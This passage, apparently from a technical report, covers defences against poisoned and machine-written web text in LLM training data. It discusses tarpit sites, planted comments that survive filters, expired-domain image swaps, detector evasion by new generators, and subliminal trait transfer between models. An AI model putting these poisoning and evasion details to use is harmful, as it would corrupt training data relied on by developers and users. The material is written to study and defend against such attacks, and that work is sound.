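Blocking known sources takes almost no computing, because the pipeline only looks up each page's address in a list. Most of the work is in keeping the list current. Zhang and colleagues found the three sites behind the 564 documents through Reddit posts, so a model developer who read them could have blocked all three sites. But Common Crawl also held 4,353 documents from two sites run by the developer of Iocaine, another tarpit, and those addresses did not appear in any post in their data. A blocklist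 built only from the posts would have missed 88.5% of the documents from these five sites.

Deciding which unknown sites to trust is harder. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call any such judgement about Common Crawl "ad-hoc at best". They suggest accepting a claim, or a caption for a picture, only if it appears on many sites. That would force an attacker to control more sites, but it would also remove facts found on only one site, such as those in an amateur's thirty years of notes on blackcurrants.

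A trustworthy site can also carry text that its owner didn't write. The gardening site might have a good article on pruning and, below it, a stranger's comment praising a useless fertiliser. Graf and colleagues estimated how often comments like this could reach a training set by inserting them into saved copies of web pages rather than live sites. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. About 72% of inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters. Together, these rates imply that such comments could reach a training set through about 0.13% of all pages. The inserted comments made no significant difference to whether a page passed, because the filters score the page as a whole.

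Graf and colleagues propose that text extractors separate comments from the main text, so that a pipeline can drop them or filter them more strictly. Comments appear on only 3.4% of pages, so dropping them would remove little data. Forums are harder to handle because visitors' posts are the main content. A developer could give less weight to forums where anyone can post without an account.

They also suggest comparing copies of a page from different crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier. This has to happen before deduplication, since a pipeline like Olmo's discards the older copies. Storage is a bigger constraint than computing. Storing a 16-byte fingerprint for each of 20 paragraphs per page would take about 80 terabytes for the 252.6 billion documents in Olmo's starting collection, which a large developer can afford. Most new comments are harmless, though, so the comparison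 can only narrow the search.

### Content hashes and delayed snapshots

When a dataset is a list of web addresses, a content hash can reveal whether a file has changed since someone compiled the list. The maintainer publishes a hash of each original file, and the developer discards any download whose hash differs. This protects against someone who buys an expired domain and replaces the images. Carlini and colleagues persuaded the maintainers of several large image collections to publish hashes, and added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the most widely used download program.

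The check takes very little computing time. One processor core that hashes 500 megabytes a second could check 400 million pictures of 100 kilobytes each in about 22 hours.

However, the check discards a lot of good data. In 2018, Carlini and colleagues downloaded Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million captioned pictures. In 2023, 2.9 million of the pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 62%, but resizing a picture or saving it again is enough to change its hash. A perceptual hash tolerates such small changes, but Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker could make a harmful picture that still matches.

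Hashes also can't detect text that was already false when the maintainer recorded its hash, or false text on new pages in Common Crawl, which have no trusted earlier copy to compare against.

Delaying the release of data can help when people review changes to it, because they have time to remove planted text. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots, which may include vandalism that editors have not yet reversed. Carlini and colleagues propose holding each snapshot back and applying trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. They estimate that a five-minute wait would capture 50% of reversals and a one-day wait would capture 90%. The main drawbacks are that the snapshots would be slightly older and the people who run Wikipedia would have more work, and the delay would not remove errors that no editor notices.

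### Running the code

Code is easier to test than prose because a computer can run it. Zhang and colleagues recommend verifying a program's behavior and the interfaces it uses. The simplest checks don't work on Poison Fountain. Its code is 99.7% syntactically valid, and a check for imports that don't resolve would flag 3.0% of it but 10.0% of The Stack, a public collection of real code, so the check would mostly remove real code.

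Running a program can expose a misused interface if the misuse causes an error, but it might not expose the swapped branches in the earlier example, which could run without one. A test can catch the swap only if it compares the program's output for a given input with the correct output. Tests that arrive with the code are weak evidence because the same person may have written both, and new tests written by a chatbot rely on a guess about what the program was for.

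No published figure gives the computing time needed to run all the code in a training set, so this is a rough estimate. At ten seconds per file on one processor core, 100 million files would take about 280,000 core-hours, or 12 days on 1,000 cores. Each program would need its own isolated environment, since some might be malicious, and many files can't run without the rest of their project. Testing only the code that the developer plans to repeat often in training would be more practical, since errors there would have the most influence.

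### Clusters of near-identical documents

An attacker who needs hundreds of documents may reuse the same text, in which case removing near-duplicates can reduce them to a few. Zhang and colleagues made 179 captures from a blogger's tarpit, but these contained only 55 distinct documents because the tarpit served the same pages under many addresses. Exact deduplication is less effective against tools that generate fresh text. It removed only 16 of 511 captures from Nepenthes and none of the 14 from Poison Fountain.

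Looser clustering could find pages that make the same unusual claim in different words. As with the image search, a small model would turn each page into a list of numbers, and an index would group pages with similar lists. At 512 bytes per page, the lists for 9.7 billion documents would take up about 5 terabytes. If each worker could process 1,000 pages a second, computing the lists would take one worker 112 days, or 100 workers about a day.

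Reviewing clusters of copied text would probably take more work than finding them, because press releases, recipes and software licences also appear on many sites. A screener could start with clusters that appeared suddenly on unrelated sites and share a rare phrase or an unsupported claim. Deduplication destroys this evidence, so the pipeline should record the size, dates and addresses of each cluster before deleting the copies.

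## How detection changes as generators improve

A detector's sensitivity depends on which models wrote the text, so Open Pangram's 72% on RAID may not hold for the next crawl. Newer models could evade a detector by writing text that is statistically the same as human text, which no detector could distinguish, or by writing differently from the models whose text the detector was trained on. So far the measurements mostly show the second kind of change, which retraining can usually fix.

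### The theoretical limit

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on how well any detector can perform. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. TV is the largest difference, across all properties a text can have, between the share of machine texts and the share of human texts with that property. For example, if 30% of machine texts and 10% of human texts contain the word "notably", the difference for that property is 0.2, so TV is at least 0.2. TV is 0 if people and the model produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

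Being flagged by a given detector is also a property of a text, so a detector's sensitivity can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. Plotting the highest possible sensitivity against the false-positive rate and measuring the area under the line gives the limit on AUC:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUC | Highest possible sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
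| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

If the total variation distance between human and machine text is 0.9, a detector's AUC could be almost perfect, but at a 1% false-positive rate it would still miss at least 9% of machine text.

The formula implies that detection is getting harder only if we also assume that better models write text with a smaller TV from human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues supported this assumption by estimating TV for four sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. There are far too many possible texts to count, so they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared sequences of groups. The estimated TV fell as the model grew. But the grouping hides most of the differences between texts, so the true TV could be much higher than the estimates.

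Test results can also put a lower limit on TV. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked current chatbots to judge texts from 24 benchmarks. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and flagged 0.01% of the English human ones, so the TV between those two groups must be at least about 0.97. A watermark can raise TV further, though it sometimes slightly lowers quality.

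### Many pages from one source

A small TV matters less when a screener has many texts from the same source. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023), a reply to Sadasivan and colleagues, proved that enough independent texts will always reveal whether a person or a model wrote them, unless TV is exactly zero. The number of texts needed grows with 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples it.

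Suppose 30% of machine-written pages and 20% of human-written pages have some feature. A screener can infer very little from finding it on one page. But a site with 400 machine-written pages would have the feature on about 120 of them, and a human-written site of the same size would have it on about 80. Flagging sites with 100 or more such pages would catch about 99% of the machine-written sites and wrongly flag fewer than 1% of the human-written ones.

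Chakraborty and colleagues also tested this on real text. A simple word-count classifier had an AUC of 0.73 when it was given one text and 0.97 when it was given two from the same source. If the scores follow a normal curve, averaging two independent ones should raise the AUC to only about 0.81, so something else in the experiment probably contributed to the gain.

Pages on a real site are not independent, because they share a template, a subject and often an author. Chakraborty and colleagues' second theorem shows that this dependence increases the number of texts needed for detection. If the scores of pages on the same site have a correlation of 0.05, 400 pages contain only about as much information as 19 independent ones.

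The proof also assumes that all the texts come from one source. That may hold for a content farm that publishes only chatbot articles. But if the gardening site has one chatbot page among 400, the site as a whole will look human-written, and a single verdict on it would let the chatbot page through. A shard of a crawl mixes thousands of authors. Scoring more of its pages gives a more precise estimate of the machine-written share but doesn't make the verdict on any single page more reliable.

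### Pleasing readers and matching human writing

A model can improve at matching human writing or at pleasing readers. A base model, such as GPT-2, learns only to predict text, so it improves by matching the distribution of its training data, most of which people wrote. Developers turn a base model into a chatbot with instruction tuning, which trains it on example answers, and often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. Readers may prefer orderly, complete answers to the mistakes, digressions and odd word choices of human prose. A model's writing can therefore improve by their standards while becoming less like a typical person's.

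*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) tested RLHF on Llama-7B, a small open model. RLHF greatly improved the model's answers, as judged by simulated annotators. The answers also became longer, more repetitive and less varied, and both trained and zero-shot detectors identified them more easily.

*Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) compared eight model variants using one detector trained on text from all of them. Accuracy was lowest for the base model, at 97.33%, and reached 100% for variants trained on preferences or to reason before answering. The test sets were small, so the gap comes from a few misclassified texts.

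The gap seems to be wider for detectors that weren't trained on base-model text. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) found that existing detectors tend to classify base-model text as human. It also found that further training on text in a base model's style made a chatbot's output look human again, though nobody had optimised it against a detector. Detectors can identify base-model text, but they probably need to be trained on examples of it.

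Instruction-tuned models appear easier to detect than base models, even though people prefer their writing. This helps screeners, because most people who publish machine text presumably get it from a chatbot. But anyone can run an open-weight base model, and a developer could train a chatbot to write less like a chatbot. With scientific images, quality and realism are nearly the same goal, since a good forged blot is one that looks like a real blot. That may be partly why reviewers did no better than chance on the 2026 forgeries.

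### Old detectors and new models

The most detailed measurements come from Nakajima and Mizuno's *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 old PNAS abstracts by reducing each one to its key points and then expanding those into a new abstract. They trained small detectors on different versions' rewrites and set every threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts.

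| Training text | Text being judged | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onward | At most 0.6% |
| All earlier OpenAI versions | GPT-5 | 26.6% |
| All earlier Meta versions | Muse-Glimmer | 3.8% |
| Muse-Glimmer | Muse-Glimmer | 97.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | Qwen3.8 | 86% |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | 99.5% |
| Any of the three GPT-5.6 models | GPT-4 | At most 0.2% |

Detectors trained on a company's earlier model versions caught at least 85% of the rewrites from 18 of the 20 versions that had a predecessor, but failed on the other two, GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer. Detection therefore did not decline steadily. Those two versions also differed most from their predecessors in vocabulary. Across all pairs of versions, the more the vocabularies differed, the less well detectors trained on one version worked on the other, with a rank correlation of −0.85.

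Muse-Glimmer's text could still be distinguished from human writing. A detector trained on it caught 97.4% of the model's rewrites at a 1% false-positive rate, so the total variation distance between those rewrites and human abstracts must be at least 0.96. Muse-Glimmer's text differed from that of Meta's earlier models, and the features older detectors had learned to use to distinguish AI text from human writing did not carry over to it.

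Zero-shot detectors aren't trained on the output of particular generators, so their accuracy should fall more slowly as generators change. *WaveDetect* (2026) reports results from EvoBench, a benchmark that follows successive versions of the same models. The AUC of a trained RoBERTa detector changed by as much as 0.55 between versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash. The AUC of Fast-DetectGPT, a zero-shot detector, changed by 0.02 to 0.11, depending on the model family, but its average was only 0.74 to 0.80.

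*When Less is More* (Han, Xu and Cai, 2026) examined how stronger generators affect the evidence in individual tokens. It used a simplified version of Fast-DetectGPT's score, which compares each token's surprisal (how improbable it is under a scoring model) with the average surprisal implied by that model's predictions. Older generators often produce improbable words where the scoring model gives one word a very high probability, which makes their text look human. Ignoring the half of the tokens with the most confident predictions raised the average AUC for five older models from 0.85 to 0.93. GPT-4o's surprisal is closer to the predicted average, and ignoring half of its tokens lowered the AUC from 0.88 to 0.84. Better calibration therefore stopped the filter from helping, but it didn't remove the basic signal. Without the filter, GPT-4o's text was slightly easier to detect than the older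 models' text, and GPT-4-Turbo's was slightly harder.

A detector can have high average accuracy and still fail on one generator. Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf (2025), in *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection*, call the problem "generative distribution drift". They combined three kinds of detector, trained them on text from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and reported 94.2% accuracy. Their drift test had 10,000 documents, including 3,000 from GPT-4 and 1,000 from Claude 3 Opus. If that accuracy applies to the drift test, the detector could have missed 580 of the 1,000 Claude texts and made no other mistakes. Screeners should therefore ask for the detector's sensitivity on each model.

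### Commercial detectors and current models

Nakajima and Mizuno also sent 400 rewrites per version to Pangram 3.3.2, then the company's default detector. It wrongly flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. The share missed was not significantly related to a model's release date. It also varied by subject, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. A developer who relied on this detector would therefore keep a larger share of the machine-written text in the health sciences than in other subjects.

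Detectors do much better in newer tests on general prose. In Desai and colleagues' study, Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of fully machine-written texts, the same share as Gemini 4 Carbon, and flagged none of 9,687 human ones. One author works for Pangram Labs. Most of the benchmarks were public, so the detectors may have seen some texts in training, but on 200 newer stories their accuracy was at most 3.4% lower. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero each caught every test text from three recent frontier models.

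Much of the difference between these results and the Muse-Glimmer figure probably comes from the task, since rewriting an abstract keeps a person's ideas and replaces the wording. Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on such texts because Pangram defines AI editing differently from the benchmarks. The chatbots did worse on these mixed texts than on fully machine-written text. In a smaller sample, Gemini 4 Carbon correctly judged the prose of 78.6% of texts with human ideas and machine wording, compared with 96.5% of those with machine ideas and wording.

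The models people use as detectors are improving too. Their average accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 in 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram 4.1 at its standard price, but price still limits how a screener can use these models. At Sol's price, checking a billion pages would cost $27 million, while auditing a random sample of 10,000 would cost $270.

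An unnoticed fall in sensitivity also makes prevalence estimates too low. Suppose models wrote 30% of a crawl and Open Pangram's sensitivity has dropped from 72% to 40%, while its false-positive rate is still 4.5%. Correcting the flagged share with the old sensitivity would give an estimate of 16%. Visokay and colleagues allowed for a single shift in error rates, which can't describe a detector that fails on one generator release and recovers after an update.

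### Retraining and how long the gap lasts

Retraining restores most of the lost detection. When Nakajima and Mizuno trained a detector on the same generator version they tested it on, it caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites. When they also trained it on all of the company's earlier versions, the median was 99.3%.

Covering every company's models at once is harder. Flagging an abstract if any of the 23 single-version detectors fired caught nearly all the rewrites, but it also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. At that rate, a developer would lose 107 million of 900 million human pages. A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 versions flagged 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though its training data included examples of them. With their thresholds raised until their combined false-positive rate was about as low, the 23 detectors still missed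 one in six of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

Ren and colleagues provide the best evidence on how long commercial detectors take to catch up with a new model. After OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, Pangram flagged only 34% of the scientific abstracts they generated with it. Detection improved substantially with Pangram 3.3.2 in May, so the gap lasted roughly two to three months. Pangram reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text at the time. Ren and colleagues suggest that text length or their unusual prompt and data might explain the difference, so the gap may not have affected other kinds of writing.

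An updated detector can still miss much of the generated text in a difficult genre. In tests on mathematical papers in their original LaTeX source, *SnapJudge* found that moving from Pangram 3.3.2 to Pangram 4 raised detection of frontier models' ordinary prose from 58.1% to 79.7%, and of their proofs from 13.4% to 36.3%.

Developers can shorten the wait by adapting a detector without labelled examples from the new model. Ren and colleagues' method needs a set of known human texts and a large unlabelled batch of current ones. It estimates what share of the batch people wrote, sets aside that share of the texts, choosing the most human-looking, trains a classifier to reject the rest, and repeats. This works because texts from the same model resemble one another. On sentences from abstracts, the method detected text from new models about as well as a detector trained on labelled examples, and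 training took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. A web crawl would be a harder test, since the classifier could learn to reject new subjects and slang along with the machine text.

It is also often reasonable for a developer to leave out the newest few crawls until an updated detector has passed a test on them. A journal doesn't have this option because it has to judge a manuscript soon after it arrives.

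### When to test again, and on what

Nakajima and Mizuno recommend retesting a detector with every model release, including on text from earlier models. The 23 model versions they studied appeared over about 38 months, or one every seven weeks on average. Testing at each release is more reliable than testing on a fixed schedule, because a scheduled test can't cover a model like Muse-Glimmer that comes out the following month. A developer should also test after any change to the detector or the pipeline, and before each training run.

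The test sample can come from the developer's own collection. For each new model:

- Take 400 human-written pages from before 2022, spread across the genres and languages that will be in the training set.
- Have the model rewrite each page, and separately have it write a new page on the same subject.
- Put all the pages through the pipeline, then measure sensitivity separately for rewritten and new pages.
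- Run the detector on several thousand other old human pages to check the false-positive rate.

Four hundred texts are enough to measure sensitivity to within about five percentage points. Open Pangram could score that many in under 15 seconds, and using Pangram 4.1 would cost about $100 for 400 pages of 500 words. Nakajima and Mizuno suggest comparing a new model's vocabulary with older models' as an early warning, but that requires generating the same sample, so a developer might as well run the detector on it.

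The sample should also include text from at least one base model and from every widely used older model that could have written pages in the crawl. Retraining a detector on text from new models can make it worse at detecting text from old ones. In 41 of 104 pairs of model versions from the same company, a detector trained on the later version caught fewer than half of the earlier version's rewrites.

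Capture dates limit how much data a developer must recheck when a new model is released, because a page captured in January 2025 can't contain text from a model released later. Old crawls don't need rescoring, and a detector that worked on the models of 2024 is still the right one for pages captured that year. If a detector's sensitivity on a new model falls below the level assumed in the error budget, the developer can hold back only the crawls captured since that model's release, until an updated detector reaches that level.

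## Deciding what to remove and testing whether it helped

After scoring a collection, a developer has to choose what happens to each flagged item. The pipeline can delete it, show it to the model less often, label it with its origin, send it to a person for review, or keep it. Deleting makes sense when the expected harm of keeping the item exceeds the expected loss from removing it. If p is the chance that the flag is right, H the harm a bad item would do, and V the value of a good one, the condition is:

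p × H > (1 − p) × V, which means p > V / (V + H)

If H and V are equal, p has to exceed 50%. Open Pangram's flags would meet that threshold if models wrote 10% of the pages in a crawl, but not if they wrote 1%. If a fluent, mostly correct chatbot page harms training only a quarter as much as a good page helps it, p has to exceed 80%. Nobody can measure H and V precisely, but even rough guesses show that one threshold shouldn't apply to everything.

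### Options for a flagged item

Removing a paper from the training data makes sense when a journal has retracted it for invented data, because the harm is large and the retraction notice leaves little doubt that the data is fake. Keeping removed items in separate storage with their detector scores is safer than erasing them, since an updated detector may no longer flag some of them.

Down-weighting suits uncertain flags in subjects where the collection has few unflagged pages, such as cancers studied mostly in Chinese hospitals. It preserves common facts better than rare ones. In a single pass through the data, showing flagged pages a tenth as often means keeping a random tenth of them. A fact that appears on 20 flagged pages then has an 88% chance of remaining on at least one, compared with 10% for a fact that appears on only one flagged page.

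A label, such as a line stating that a journal retracted the paper, keeps the text and adds information. Labels are only as reliable as the evidence for them, so they work best when based on watermarks, origin records or retraction lists. Gracia tested labels, but not in training data.

Human review is too slow for most web pages. If a detector flags 99 million pages out of a billion, reading them at one minute each would take about 900 people a full year of work. Reviewers' time is better spent on rare or influential items and on the audit samples described below.

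Keeping a flagged page can also be the right decision, since the chatbot's correct advice on pruning blackcurrants does no obvious harm.

### Using only old pages

The simplest policy is to use only pages that an archive captured before ChatGPT's release, which requires no detector. There is plenty of such text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) uses a pre-2023 version of Common Crawl that holds 240 trillion tokens, about 40 times as many as Olmo 3's final mix. But strict filtering reduces it to about 3.8 trillion, which is less than Olmo 3 used.

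The main drawback is that a model trained this way would, by December 2026, lack information from the past four years. It could still give sound advice on pruning plants, but its advice on a programming library that changed in 2024 would be wrong. It also could not identify older medical trials that journals have since retracted. A cut-off date also leaves in the many fabricated papers published before ChatGPT.

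Mixing old and new crawls avoids most of this problem. If old crawls supply 80% of the tokens and a 2026 crawl supplies 20%, and models wrote 23.6% of the newer text, then 4.7% of the mixture is machine-written. The developer can reduce that share further by taking new pages mainly on subjects that change quickly, or from .edu and .gov sites, which have less machine-written text.

### Resampling with a detector

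Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested down-weighting by its effect on the trained model. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles and had it write continuations of them. They mixed the results with the human text and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the starting model on the mixture, then repeated the process for nine generations. A detector gave each text a probability q of being machine-written, and the chance of drawing that text for training was proportional to:

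(1 − q)^b

A larger b favours human-looking text more strongly. With b = 2, a text with q = 0.1 gets 81 times the weight of one with q = 0.9. The researchers drew 1.5 times as many texts as the pool contained, using no text more than ten times.

When half of the pool was human-written, resampling lowered the final GPT-2 model's perplexity on real text by 4% to 26% compared with training on the whole pool, depending on the decoding method used to generate text. For SmolLM2, a newer small model, the reduction was 1.5% to 2.5%. Resampling even outperformed training on the human texts alone, though some of that advantage may come from longer training, since the resampled set was considerably larger.

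The detector was good but far from perfect, with an AUC of 0.943 on unfamiliar subjects and an unfamiliar generator. In the published version of the study, Drayson and colleagues tested four models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and reached the same conclusion. All of these experiments used fine-tuning, and the synthetic text came from small models. On the web, resampling would fail for any generator whose text the detector can't recognise, because that text would keep nearly its full weight.

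### Filtering for variety

A filter can also select for variety without estimating who wrote a text. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, used a measure based on repetition. For each word in a document of n words, a program finds the shortest sequence starting there that has not appeared earlier in the document. If Λᵢ is the length of that sequence for word i, the score is:

entropy rate = n log₂ n / Σ Λᵢ

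In a 1,500-word document, an average length of 3 gives a score of 3.5 bits per word, and an average of 8, which means much more repetition, gives 1.3. The program needs no language model and takes less than 10 milliseconds per document.

Mitchell fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on its own output for six generations. In each, the model wrote 80 documents, and a filter chose 40 of them for the next round of training. One series of models used the repetition score, one used the model's own uncertainty about each word, and one used random selection. These are the results after six generations, compared with random selection:

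| Filter | Different three-word sequences | Vocabulary | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition score | +42% | +30% | −19% |
| Model's uncertainty | +7% | +4% | −3% |

None of the differences in the second row was statistically significant. The uncertainty filter failed because, after one round of training, the model was about equally uncertain about every document, so the ranking contained almost no information. Before training, the ranking had mostly reflected how familiar the topic was.

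Preserving variety did not prevent a drop in ability. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell from 72.9% to about 65% in all three series. Scores on general knowledge and school mathematics did not differ significantly between the series either. The experiment added no human text, so it is closer to a company reusing its own model's output than to a web crawl. The results still show that a developer who looks only at benchmark averages could miss a large change in variety.

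### When collapse occurs

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested whether synthetic data does less harm when it is added to the old data than when it replaces it. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple stories, had each model write a new set of stories, and trained the next model from scratch. The error on test stories rose with every round when each new set replaced the last, but stayed level or fell when they kept the original stories and all the later sets.

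They also proved a result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Every round adds a new error of about the same size. If the developer keeps all the data, the new batch in round i is only one of i batches, so its error has 1/i as much influence. Squaring that gives the contribution to the squared error, and the total after many rounds is:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64

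The error therefore never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first model. The other policies do worse:

| Training data in each round | Approximate error after 10 rounds, first model = 1 | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Newest synthetic batch only | 10 | Grows without limit |
| Newest synthetic data only, with a larger batch each round | 2.9 | Grows slowly without limit |
| The real data and every synthetic batch | 1.5 | Stays below 1.64 |

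Keeping the data did not prevent every loss. In an experiment with pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite, which is that making as little as 1% of the data synthetic can cause collapse. They also studied regression, but they assumed that synthetic data gives systematically different answers from real data, that its share p stays fixed, and that the total amount of data grows without limit. With real data alone, the error from having too few examples would shrink towards zero. With synthetic data in the mix, the error never falls below a floor:

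extra error ≈ p² × (extra error from training on synthetic data alone)

Dohmatob and colleagues call this collapse because adding more data eventually stops helping, though the error floor can be very low. With 1% synthetic data, the floor is 0.01% of the extra error from purely synthetic training. With 23.6% synthetic data, it is 5.6%.

The two results are compatible. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count collapse as avoided if the error stays bounded, even if it never falls below the first model's. In their regression it never does, because every later batch contains only what earlier models learned from the original data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating too much synthetic data can leave a model worse than one trained purely on real data. The floor on error matters to a developer who hopes that more web text will keep improving the model, even if there is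 no risk of a runaway decline.

Dohmatob and colleagues argue that down-weighting can't remove the floor unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero as the data grows. Lowering the floor may be enough in practice. In their formula, reducing the share from 23.6% to 4.7%, as in the mixture of old and new crawls, lowers the floor about 25-fold. The formula comes from a very simple model, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. It also treats synthetic text as unselected, whereas some people correct a chatbot's answer before publishing it.

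Even a perfect record of a model's past output would not always show which data to remove. Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, studied an idealised learner that must produce new valid sentences while an adversary mixes its earlier outputs into the examples. Ignoring every example that matches an earlier output can discard real evidence, because some of those outputs were valid and may appear later as genuine examples. The learner can't tell these from repeats of its own output. Racca and colleagues proved that this replay is harmless for some goals and makes others impossible. A developer who deletes everything bearing its own watermark faces a milder version of the problem, because this also removes correct and useful text.

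### The case against removing everything synthetic

Models can tolerate a lot of bad text. Mohri and colleagues compared a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample gave the best results after enough training. They then added other documents whose words they had shuffled. Even adding twice as much shuffled text as ordinary text eventually improved the 330-million-parameter model, perhaps because it could still learn which words occur together.

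Filtering still makes sense at current training scales. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the full 240 trillion tokens would beat training on a standard filtered version only with about 10^30 computing operations, 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. Strict filtering also helps for languages with less text. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that training repeatedly on a small, high-quality German selection beat a single pass through a larger, less filtered one.

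Mohri and colleagues expect text to remain harmful at any scale if it looks ordinary but gives wrong answers, such as "The capital of France is Copenhagen". A large model can learn that scrambled pages are a separate kind of text, but it has no similar cue for a false statement on an ordinary page. Dohmatob and colleagues' floor has the same cause, since their synthetic data pairs ordinary questions with wrong answers. Both studies therefore suggest that fabricated and planted data deserve more screening effort than text that is merely machine-written. Mohri and colleagues' pages predate 2023, so their results don't show whether large amounts of chatbot text would do harm.

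Adding synthetic data deliberately can help. Datology AI's *BeyondWeb* describes a collection in which language models rewrite good web pages as questions and answers, lessons and other formats. In its comparisons of synthetic datasets, 40% of the training tokens were synthetic and 60% came from RedPajama, an ordinary web collection. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the BeyondWeb mix averaged 63.7% on 14 tests, 7.1 points more than one trained on RedPajama alone. Datology AI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in this result. It also rewrote pages from a selected, high-quality source, so some of the gain may come from the selection. Having a model continue web pages instead of rewriting them was little better than repeating the original pages.

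Other synthetic text has done worse. *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2024) mixed human text with Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written textbooks, blog posts and stories. A 237-million-parameter model averaged 33.6% on six tests when trained on 25% synthetic data and 32.7% when trained on synthetic data alone. Its perplexity on other text rose with the synthetic share. Datology AI's 8-billion-parameter model beat one trained with Cosmopedia by 5.1 points, so how developers make synthetic data can matter as much as how much they use.

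To estimate how much undeclared synthetic text was in their crawls, FineWeb's developers counted words typical of ChatGPT. Models trained on crawls with more of these words performed no worse. This is mildly reassuring, but such words are a crude measure, and the work dates from 2024. Visokay and colleagues' growth rates imply that models had written only about 6% of pages at the start of that year.

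### Traits that pass through clean data

The origin of synthetic data can matter even when its content looks harmless. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a "student" model on them. When the two models shared the same base model, the student sometimes acquired the teacher's preference. Searching the training data for animal names could not have caught this, because it contained none.

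Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. Their Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals before training, and in 50.4% after training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. The share fell to 19.9% when they changed the opening instruction from "You are Qwen" to "You are ChatGPT", and to 12.9% when they left the instruction out. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that leaves the model's weights alone and trains a small set of additions to them. The effect was weak when the additions were very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights.

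Subliminal transfer from a web crawl therefore seems unlikely, since developers train all the weights on text from many unrelated sources. The risk is greater when they later fine-tune a model on the output of a closely related one. Nief and colleagues' explanation may not cover every case, because Cloud and colleagues also found strong, consistent effects through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is secret.

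A developer can reduce the risk by recording which model wrote each synthetic batch and using a teacher with a different base model from the student's. A developer with access to both models can also try the more direct remedy of excluding from training the few tokens at which the teacher's and the student's predictions differ. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues that eliminated the effect this way.

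### A worked audit

An audit should test whether the flags are right and whether acting on them improves the model. Suppose a detector flags 1 million pages in a collection of 10 million. The developer draws 400 flagged pages and 2,000 unflagged ones at random, and checkers who can't see the scores decide which ones a model wrote. They can look for watermarks, compare older captures of the same page, run a second detector that makes different mistakes, and ask the site's owner. Some pages will remain undecided, so the developer should calculate the results twice, counting those pages first as human-written and then as machine-written.

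Suppose the checkers find that models wrote 300 of the flagged pages and 60 of the unflagged ones:

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that are right | 300 / 400 | 75% |
| Unflagged pages that models wrote | 60 / 2,000 | 3% |
| Machine-written share of the collection | 0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 3% | 10.2% |
| Sensitivity | 7.5% / 10.2% | 74% |
| False-positive rate | 2.5% / 89.8% | 2.8% |

The unflagged sample has to be larger because a small error in its 3% rate has a large effect on the sensitivity estimate. With 2,000 pages, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.3% to 3.8%, and that uncertainty alone would put sensitivity between 69% and 79%. Checking only flagged pages would give no information about misses.

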